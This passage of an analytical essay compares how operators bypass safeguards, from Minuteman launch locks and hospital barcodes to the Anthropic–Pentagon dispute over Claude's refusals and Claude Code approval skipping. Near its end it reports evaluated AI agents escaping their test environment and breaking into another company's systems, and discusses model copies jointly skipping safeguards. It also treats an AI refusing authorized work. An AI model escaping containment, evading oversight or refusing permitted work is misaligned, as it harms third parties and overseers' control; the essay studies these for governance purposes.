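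Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press). He rejected the First Amendment claim because, in his view, the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported regulating AI. He also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

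The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" partly explains why the rulings conflict, but the judges also disagreed about why the department acted. Lin's view of the motive is more convincing. Michael listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons its risk level had risen, and he is unlikely to have been close to a deal with a company he believed might sabotage American forces. Katsas's argument about refusals is stronger, because the CDC's experience shows that a model can decline legitimate work and that the customer may need the supplier's help to correct it.

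Katsas's reasoning, however, overlooks that the department demanded a change to the contract, which would not have removed the refusals already trained into Claude. The government also told Lin that it feared secret changes to the model whatever its contractual rights were, and she took this as a concession that signing would not have saved the company. The department could reply that a supplier who has promised "all lawful uses" is in breach if its model refuses one, and so has a reason to train the refusals out. That is a fair commercial argument, but it is about getting a product that works, and the department could have bought another product.

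On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for basing key parts of its ruling on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

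The request was apparently still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defense work. The bans Lin ruled unlawful were the wider ones, on use by other agencies and on contractors' unrelated business.

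### Lawful command and a supplier's veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His objection rests on a serious principle, that the president and the secretary answer to voters, Congress and the courts for how the country fights, while an AI company does not. Thayer (2026) makes the case more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the department. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of a system that a mission depends on.

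Vague terms add to that uncertainty. Suppose an analyst wants Claude to search the phone records of 5,000 Americans who have called numbers linked to a foreign spy. The department's lawyers might call this a targeted search, and Anthropic's might call it mass surveillance. Officers could not rely on the system in their plans until someone settled the question. A columnist for Lawfare, a site about law and national security, called the government's action "simple and overt retaliation" but also said Anthropic's red lines "need some refinement".

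The claim that a veto could fail troops in action is weaker, at least for these two exclusions. A contract term cannot stop a model that is already running on the department's computers, although a trained refusal can, and nobody can test a model on every request that might come up in a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might together justify the ban. But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so buying from a competitor would not remove the problem.

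NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the excluded purposes. If so, the exclusions would have restricted the department little outside borderline cases, and its main objection was to letting a supplier decide which cases were borderline.

### Unsafe models and gaps in the law

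Anthropic defended its two exclusions on different grounds. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Suppliers often make engineering judgments like this. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, can set a maximum speed without claiming authority over how the air force operates. The department can test Anthropic's judgment, and better models may make it obsolete. However, a pilot can exceed the speed limit to escape a missile without the manufacturer's permission, and a contract that forbids a use outright needs a similar exception for emergencies.

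Amodei made Anthropic's main argument on surveillance when he told the department that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways existing law does not address. Suppose, for example, that an agency may lawfully buy commercial records of people's movements, purchases and contacts, and that an analyst needs a week to combine them into a profile of one person. A hundred analysts could profile about 5,000 people a year. One copy of a program that does the same job in a minute could profile about 500,000. A contract allowing "all lawful uses" would permit this larger scale of surveillance without any change in the law.

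Anthropic knows more than the department about how its models fail, but it has no special authority to decide how much surveillance Americans should live under. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* accepts that limits on use are legal and common in contracts, but raises concerns about private companies using their leverage to settle fundamental questions of privacy and national security. Such an exclusion is also a weak protection, because it binds the department only when it uses one company's product. These are good reasons for Congress to set the limit, but not for Anthropic to sell its model in the meantime for a use it objects to.

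### Who the overseer is

With Minuteman, everyone agreed on who was in charge. McNamara, the defense secretary, believed that the missiles needed a working lock, and SAC ran them without one. In 2026 the defense secretary wanted the limit removed, while Anthropic, which made the product, wanted to keep it. The two cases would be more alike if Boeing had refused to deliver Minuteman equipment without a code lock while McNamara insisted on having none.

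If the overseer is whoever imposes a safeguard and relies on it, Anthropic was the overseer and the department was the operator. The department would reject that description because it regards itself as the overseer of its forces and suppliers, under the president, Congress and the courts. The law gives neither side authority over the other on this point. Anthropic may decline to sell for certain uses, and the department may buy elsewhere, as both Lin and Anthropic accepted. If each side had stopped there, nobody would have had to decide which of them was the overseer. A statute on autonomous weapons or surveillance would settle the question by making the department an operator under limits set by Congress.

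The government does not object to limits on AI when it helps set them. Anthropic's public model Claude Fable 5 returned on July 1 with new safety filters after a 19-day suspension. *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, published in the newsletter speechmap, reports that the Commerce Department had reviewed how readily these filters would block a request. It criticizes the two sides for negotiating in private and publishing no standard. In this case, the government was an overseer and Anthropic was the operator.

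The department also differed from SAC by making its demand openly, in writing, and negotiating for months, much as the armed services had argued openly against coded locks in the early 1960s. Asking for the change instead of working around the limits gave Anthropic the chance to refuse and the courts something to review. The department could have signed the contract and quietly ignored the exclusions. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, so, like McNamara, it would have believed in a safeguard it could not check.

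## Why operators disable safeguards and what has stopped them

The Defense Department openly demanded the removal of limits it disliked. Most other operators got around theirs, and they differed in what they could gain and in who would have been harmed by a mistake.

| Case | Who weakened the safeguard | Did the overseer know? | Cost in daily use | Who would bear the loss | How the practice ended |
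|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman enable code before 1977 | SAC, if a working lock ever existed | McNamara apparently did not | Almost none, but SAC feared delay in a war | The public, at home and abroad | A new panel required an outside code |
| Launch officers asleep on duty | The crews | Commanders did, according to Blair | Staying awake for a whole shift | The public | SAC allowed one officer to sleep from 1977 |
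| Four keys in one room at Malmstrom | The wing, after SAC told it to find a way | SAC did; people above it perhaps did not | Ten missiles that nobody could launch | The public | A second launch center came into service |
| British bombs without coded locks | The Royal Navy objected and the government gave way | Yes | Unknown, because nobody fitted a lock | The public | The last bomb left service in 1998 |
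| German machine guards | Operators, often with their managers' consent | Managers often did | Lost time, a poor view, some jobs impossible | Mainly the operator | It continues |
| Hospital barcode checks | Nurses | Only in part, since copied barcodes left no trace | Failed scans, false alarms, extra trips | The patient | It continues |
| Approval requests in Claude Code | Users | Users were their own overseers | Constant interruptions | The user, the employer, sometimes outsiders | An automatic check replaced most requests in 2026 |
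| Review of Lavender's targets | Officers and the army, by the officers' account | Yes, by the same account | Time spent on each target | People in Gaza | Unknown |
| Limits on Claude Gov | The Defense Department demanded their removal | Yes | Little, by the department's account | People under surveillance or near an autonomous weapon | The department banned Claude; the case continues |

The people who weakened a safeguard would usually have borne only a small part of the harm. German machine operators are the exception, because they bypassed guards that protected their own hands. Daily inconvenience doesn't explain every case either, and it explains Minuteman least of all.

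### Feaver on civilians and soldiers

Peter Feaver, who wrote about the always/never dilemma, later developed a general theory of how civilians control soldiers. *Agency Theory*, an article about his 2003 book *Armed Servants*, traces the theory to the economic problem of how an employer can know whether an employee is "working" or "shirking". In Feaver's sense, a general who works hard toward a goal the civilians did not choose is shirking. Civilians may also care how the military does a job, so a command can carry out its main task very well and still shirk on the safeguards.

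According to Feaver, soldiers are more likely to shirk if they want something different from the civilians, expect not to get caught, or expect no punishment if they are. He thinks economists' usual assumption that punishment follows automatically is wrong for armed forces.

The theory fits SAC fairly well. McNamara and SAC both wanted missiles that would launch when ordered, but only McNamara seems to have cared about the lock. Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains that in Feaver's theory, civilians monitor less intrusively when monitoring takes more effort. Here it would have taken very little, because an aide could have read the unclassified manual or gone to look at the eight wheels. McNamara lacked a disinterested adviser who knew that the wheels mattered. *Agency Theory* compares civilians who take military advice to car owners who must rely on a mechanic to tell them which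 repairs they need.

At Malmstrom, SAC had asked for a way to launch the missiles, so the wing had little to fear from SAC and more from outside investigators. If Sagan is right that someone altered the evidence, Feaver's theory explains why.

The theory works less well in factories. Many German firms tolerated the bypassing of safeguards, and some expected it. An operator who leaves a guard open at such a firm is doing what the overseer wants, even if it breaks the safety rules.

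Feaver also writes that "civilians have the right to be wrong" in a democracy. Officers may argue against an order as hard as they like but must then carry it out. By that standard, the services did nothing improper by opposing PALs in the early 1960s, provided they installed the locks once Kennedy had decided.

### When disabling a safeguard pays

Suppose a company uses software that could do great damage in the wrong hands, and a safeguard blocks requests that look dangerous. All figures in this example are invented.

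The safeguard wrongly blocks 1 percent of the company's 10,000 legitimate requests a year. Each wrong block costs $50 in lost time, for a total of $5,000 a year. The safeguard also lowers the yearly chance of a $100 million disaster by 0.1 percentage points, which prevents an expected loss of $100,000 a year. It saves 20 times what it costs, so an overseer who cares about the whole loss will want to keep it.

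But suppose the company would bear only 1 percent of the loss and strangers would bear the rest. The safeguard is then worth $1,000 a year to the company and costs it $5,000. Switching it off saves the company a net $4,000 a year and raises everyone else's expected loss by $99,000.

Put generally, an operator gains by disabling a safeguard when

legitimate uses × false-alarm rate × cost of each wrong block > operator's share × reduction in the chance of disaster × total loss.

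The false-alarm rate here is the share of legitimate uses that the safeguard blocks. The table gives the operator's best choice for different rates and shares.

| False-alarm rate | Yearly cost of wrong blocks | Operator bears 1% of the loss ($1,000) | Operator bears 10% ($10,000) | Operator bears all of it ($100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $500 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 1% | $5,000 | Disable | Keep | Keep |
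| 5% | $25,000 | Disable | Disable | Keep |
| 25% | $125,000 | Disable | Disable | Disable |

In the bottom row, the overseer is wrong to insist on the safeguard, because it does more harm than it prevents, even counting the whole loss. In the other rows, the overseer should want to keep it, and the operator's choice depends on how much of the loss the operator bears. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, an operator will keep the safeguard only if the operator bears more than 5 percent of the loss.

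Punishment deters operators less than one might expect. Suppose the overseer catches a tenth of the operators who disable the safeguard each year and fines half of those $50,000. The expected fine is $2,500. For an operator who also bears 1 percent of the loss, or $1,000, disabling the safeguard has an expected cost of $3,500 but saves $5,000, so the operator still disables it. If the overseer catches a fifth of them, the expected fine doubles to $5,000 and the operator does better to comply.

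Operators act on their own estimate of the danger, which may be too low. Someone who would bear 10 percent of the loss from a disaster, but thinks it is only a tenth as likely as it really is, will behave like someone who would bear 1 percent and judges the risk correctly. This helps explain the behavior of the German machine operators, who thought bypassing guards was much less dangerous than inspectors did.

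For SAC, almost the only drawback of a lock was that it might fail during a war. SAC's officers would have suffered as much as anyone from an unauthorized launch, but they thought one very unlikely, and they were the ones who answered for a failed retaliation. They also had some reason to distrust new safety devices. Schlosser recounts that batteries in early PALs tended to run down without warning, which left the weapons locked. In the mid-1960s, a safety mechanism in the W-47, a submarine missile's warhead, caused so much trouble that there was almost no confidence the warhead would work. The Livermore weapons laboratory tried for four years to fix the mechanism and failed, and the Navy had to replace all the warheads.

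### How bypassing becomes routine

Most nurses who stick a barcode on a door frame have not weighed the risk. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen thought that organizations drift toward accidents without anyone choosing to take the risk.

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as having three limits: business failure, unbearable workload, and unsafe operation. Managers push work away from business failure and workers look for ways to save effort, and both pressures move work toward the safety limit. People find the easier methods through small daily variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules.

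Extra layers of protection can hide the drift, because breaking one of several defenses has no immediate effect. Rasmussen therefore expected the defenses to decay over time wherever cost pressure dominated. He gave the example of the Zeebrugge ferry accident, in which people in different parts of a shipping company had each tried to cut costs and could not see how their decisions combined.

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces this drift under various conditions. The simulation is evidence that Rasmussen's idea is coherent, but not that any particular organization behaves this way.

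Rasmussen's account fits the hospitals well, and also the Claude Code testers, who caught fewer dangerous commands as they answered more requests. It also helps explain why workarounds are so common. People who write rules cannot foresee every local difficulty, so workers almost never follow the rules to the letter. Civil servants can even strike by following their rules exactly. But Malmstrom's officers rewired a launch center within days, rather than drifting into a workaround, because their commander wanted ten missiles ready.

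Scott Snook, a lieutenant colonel and himself a victim of friendly fire according to Princeton University Press, studied how American forces came to shoot down two of their own Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Leemann (2011), in *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, sets out the four stages of what Snook called practical drift:

1. Planners write strict rules on the assumption that every unit's work closely affects every other's.
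2. Units follow the rules, although in daily work they have little to do with each other.
3. Units replace the rules with methods that suit their own tasks, while assuming that everyone else still follows the rules.
4. A rare event makes the units depend on each other again, and their methods do not match.

Snook's addition to Rasmussen is the assumption about other people in the third stage, and it closely fits the Minuteman veto. A launch officer who disconnects the alarms and falls asleep can assume that the other four crews are awake to stop a lone launch vote, but an officer in each of the other centers can assume the same. Something similar may have happened before the strike on the school in Minab, if each person who approved the target assumed that someone else had rechecked the old intelligence.

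Snook warned that the tighter the rules are, the further practice can drift from them. The German insurers' finding of more bypassing on machines built since 1995 is consistent with that. SAC's unlock code was much stricter than anything before it, however, and there is no public report of a crew getting around it. Officers could drift from the rule against sleeping because only their obedience enforced it, but they had no way to know the code until headquarters sent it.

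### Vaughan on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had advised against launching below 53°F because cold could affect the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets. It was 36°F at liftoff. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the sociologist Diane Vaughan first thought managers had knowingly broken rules, but found in the archives that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedure.

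Engineers had seen problems with the seals on earlier flights and tried to fix them each time. The shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA began to treat the flaw as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The University of Chicago Press describes it as slowly reclassifying "not okay" circumstances as "okay."

One test of Vaughan's theory is whether people hid what they were doing, since nobody needs to hide something they consider normal. SAC printed the zeros in an unclassified manual, which fits the theory. If officers altered the evidence at Malmstrom, they knew they had done something wrong, and the theory does not apply there. Blair's account of commanders who overlooked forbidden naps also implies that the commanders still recognized the naps as violations.

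The theory also requires repeated warnings that people learn to discount. Nurses got many such warnings from alarms that were usually false. SAC had none, since no unauthorized Minuteman launch or near miss of that kind is on public record.

People also relax rules for good reasons. An experienced Claude Code user who stops approving every command may have learned that most of them are harmless. NASA's engineers also thought they were learning from successful flights, but those flights were useful evidence only about launches in similar weather, and provided very little about a launch at 36°F. Good results justify relaxing a rule only if they come from conditions like those in which the danger would appear.

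### Sagan and the high-reliability school

In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley began studying organizations that handled dangerous technology with very few accidents. They chose air traffic control, a California electricity company and two aircraft carriers. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features Sagan found in their work, including leaders who put safety first, duplicate channels and equipment, a strong culture, constant training and learning from mistakes. The researchers believed that a well-designed organization could "compensate for well-known human frailties", in Sagan's words.

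The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect each other quickly. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, credits Sagan with turning the two views into rival theories. Todd LaPorte, who led the Berkeley group, denied that the views conflicted.

Sagan tested them on American nuclear forces, which had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid accidents but still had many. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes one of his examples. At four in the morning on October 26, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an Atlas missile took off from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. It carried a test vehicle without a warhead. The base had planned the flight before the crisis and nobody had canceled it, and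 leaders in Washington did not know about it. Nine missiles with nuclear warheads stood nearby.

SAC had most of the features on the Berkeley list, so the Minuteman cases support Sagan more than his opponents. SAC's strong culture supported the requirement that missiles always launch when ordered, and Colonel Andrus was proud of having outsmarted a weapon system to meet that requirement. The cases suggest that such a culture makes people reliable at their main task, but that they may be so committed to the task that they bypass a safeguard.

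Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, make a related criticism of the Berkeley group. Safety is the main goal in air traffic control and on an aircraft carrier in peacetime, and a carrier can cancel flights in bad weather with little loss. Most organizations have a different main goal, which may conflict with safety. They also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he considered only one remedy, adding backup devices. Engineers can also remove a hazard or make a system simpler. Adding backups can do harm. In 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt.

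Bourrier compared four nuclear power plants and found that informal adjustments to the rules were frequent at some and rare at others. She concluded that some organizational designs are "more transgression prone than others". This implies that overseers can reduce workarounds by changing how the organization is designed, without finding more obedient people.

### Five remedies

The unlock code, held outside the launch crew, is the clearest success among these cases. Arceneaux, in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, points out that every nuclear state must at some point give the soldiers who launch its weapons the ability to do so, so the choice is when. SAC used the code to delay that handover from peacetime until the launch order arrived. Such a code can fail if an attack kills everyone who holds it. British submarines cannot depend on one because they may have to act after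 their government is gone.

**Lowering the burden** of a safeguard gives operators less reason to disable it. In the invented example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent makes the safeguard worth keeping for an operator who bears only 1 percent of the loss. The best real evidence is the drop in harmful errors after the hospital began dispensing barcoded single doses. But Rasmussen warned that people often adapt to a wider safety margin by working closer to the limit. German workers did this when they used the "process observation" mode for jobs that did not need it.

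**A benefit to the operator** can be a reason to keep a safeguard, but only if the benefit depends on the safeguard. SAC accepted the outside code as part of a plan that let it staff its launch centers with a third fewer crews. If SAC could have let officers sleep without the new panel, it would have had no financial reason to buy one. In the invented example, a benefit worth more than $4,000 a year would persuade the 1 percent operator to keep the safeguard.

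Inspectors should check whether a safeguard is switched on and also test what it does. McNamara trusted a lock that he had apparently never had anyone check. Rasmussen wrote that no control system "will perform better than its measuring channel", and McNamara had no such channel. Anthropic tested a safeguard by slipping dangerous commands into ordinary approval requests. Most testers approved the dangerous command, a problem that a list of settings would have missed because every tester had approval requests turned on.

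**A visible record of bypasses** helps only if it catches the important ones and someone can act on it. The hospital logs did not catch copied barcodes. NASA had every waiver on paper, but there were so many that even choosing which to deal with first was difficult. According to Dulac and colleagues, the shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure, alone or together with a backup's, could destroy it, and at any time NASA had over 3,000 waivers that let it fly with unresolved problems. Patient Safety Learning's *Diane Vaughan's theory of the normalisation of deviance* observes that outsiders notice deviant behavior that insiders have come to accept, which is a reason to let someone from outside read the record.

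There is little evidence for these remedies. Only one nuclear case combines an outside key with a benefit to the operator, and it does not show whether either would have worked alone. If overseers can adopt only one remedy, they should probably inspect the actual settings, because they cannot sensibly choose among the others until they know what operators are doing.

### No launch, other layers and unreported successes

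Nobody ever launched a missile without authorization under the old Minuteman arrangements, as their defenders can fairly point out, but that record rules out only very large risks. Even if the chance of an unauthorized launch had been 18 percent a year, there would have been about a 1 in 20 chance of going 15 years without one.

Near misses can tell us more than a record of no disasters. In *Testing Organisation Man*, Craig accepts Sagan's evidence that accidents during the Cuban missile crisis almost started a nuclear exchange. But a code lock on Minuteman would have done little to prevent these incidents, which were mostly accidents and false alarms. They are good evidence that SAC made dangerous mistakes, but not that leaving out the lock was one of them.

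The missiles still had other layers of protection. But the keys, the second vote and the veto all depended on launch officers, so crews that slept or conspired could weaken more than one of them at once.

The hardest objection to answer is that people write about safeguards that someone bypassed and seldom about those that worked, which is true of most of these cases. The German respondents estimated that more than 60 percent of protective devices had no bypass, and nurses at the American hospitals recorded no override for about nine medicines in ten. Even these figures come from places where researchers expected trouble.

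The same problem affects the disagreement between Sagan and the Berkeley group. According to Bourrier, Sagan and Perrow worked mostly from documents written after something had gone wrong, while the Berkeley researchers watched people on ordinary days. Perrow accused the Berkeley researchers of getting too close to their subjects to judge them fairly. Both methods are biased. We can use the cases to explain how operators come to disable safeguards, but not to estimate what share of safeguards will be disabled.

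### The nuclear lock in writing about AI

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites PALs as a precedent for controlling the training of AI models. Under its proposal, AI chips would run a job only after several parties had signed it cryptographically. The paper calls this proposal speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios.

The paper describes PALs as requiring "multiple authorized individuals" to unlock a weapon. That was true of the lock Harold Agnew showed to Congress, for which two people each knew half the number. But a PAL only checks a code, so how many people must agree depends on who holds the code. The history is also less encouraging than the comparison implies, because the armed services opposed the locks, which then spread slowly.

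Requiring every party to sign could also give operators a strong reason to get around the lock. If each of five signers is available and willing 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five will sign a legitimate job only 77 percent of the time. If any three are enough, the job will be approved 99.9 percent of the time. Minuteman's designers faced the same choice when they required two votes from five centers.

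*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes model locking, which is closer to the unlock code. During training, chips would encrypt a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The developer could still train and test the model, but could not use it outside a secured environment until an oversight body supplied a key. The paper acknowledges that this would not prevent misuse inside the developer's own organization. It also suggests audits to confirm that high-risk projects use the locking chips, a kind of inspection that McNamara never had.

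*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the safeguards on chemical, biological and nuclear technology as a template for AI. It calls safeguards built into AI models fairly robust, since some systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass them before one succeeded. This is encouraging evidence about attacks by outsiders, but an operator that controls the settings may not need to bypass a safeguard, because it can switch the safeguard off.

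The paper also notes that the best methods may change every year and that most government agencies lack the expertise to identify new ones. McNamara had the same problem, but his aides would have had years to find the relevant paragraph in the manual.

### Faster changes and different operators

SAC took about 17 months to go from approving the unlock panel to letting officers sleep underground. Anthropic could change how Claude Code asked for approval with a software update. An overseer can therefore repair an AI safeguard quickly, but an operator can remove one just as fast and restore it before an inspection. Unlike the panel's wheels, an AI safeguard has no physical setting that an inspector can read by walking into the room.

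Unlike a Minuteman panel, however, software can report its own settings. Anthropic knew how many Claude Code users had written rules to skip approval, but it could see nothing the Defense Department did with Claude Gov. Whether overseers can see a change depends on who receives the reports, and they can decide that before they hand over the system.

A supplier that runs a model on its own computers can keep an outside key without any special chips, because every request must go through the supplier. It loses that control if it installs the model on the customer's machines, and loses it completely if it publishes the weights. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear technology, which needs rare materials and complex facilities, with published AI models, which spread cheaply. It argues that rules for AI must therefore work at "software speed", and that treaties like those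 used in arms control may be too slow.

AI companies are also operators. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies Vaughan's theory to them and finds strong pressure from commercial competition and from rivalry between the United States and China. It points out that the companies write, carry out and enforce the safety policies meant to limit their own releases. Standards can slip this way even if everyone acts in good faith. This arrangement is beginning to change, and by the end of 2026 New York and California had laws requiring some outside reporting.

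An AI agent can also be the operator. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing evaluation combined several security flaws to escape their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Leicht stresses in *Locked Down* that nobody had instructed the model to do this. With enough time and skill, a launch officer might also have found a way around the unlock code, but officers had careers to lose and few were engineers.

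Feaver's theory gives limited help when the operator is an AI agent. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model that misbehaves, but it is unclear whether an agent in the middle of a task considers that possibility as an officer would consider a court-martial. Keys held by someone else and outside inspection carry over better to AI agents because they do not depend on the operator's fear of punishment, provided the agent cannot reach the key or alter the inspector's records.

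The two-person rule works poorly if both "people" are copies of one AI model. Two launch officers could make the same mistake because they had the same training, but they were still different people. Copies of a model have the same weights, so an argument that persuades one to skip a safeguard may well persuade the other.
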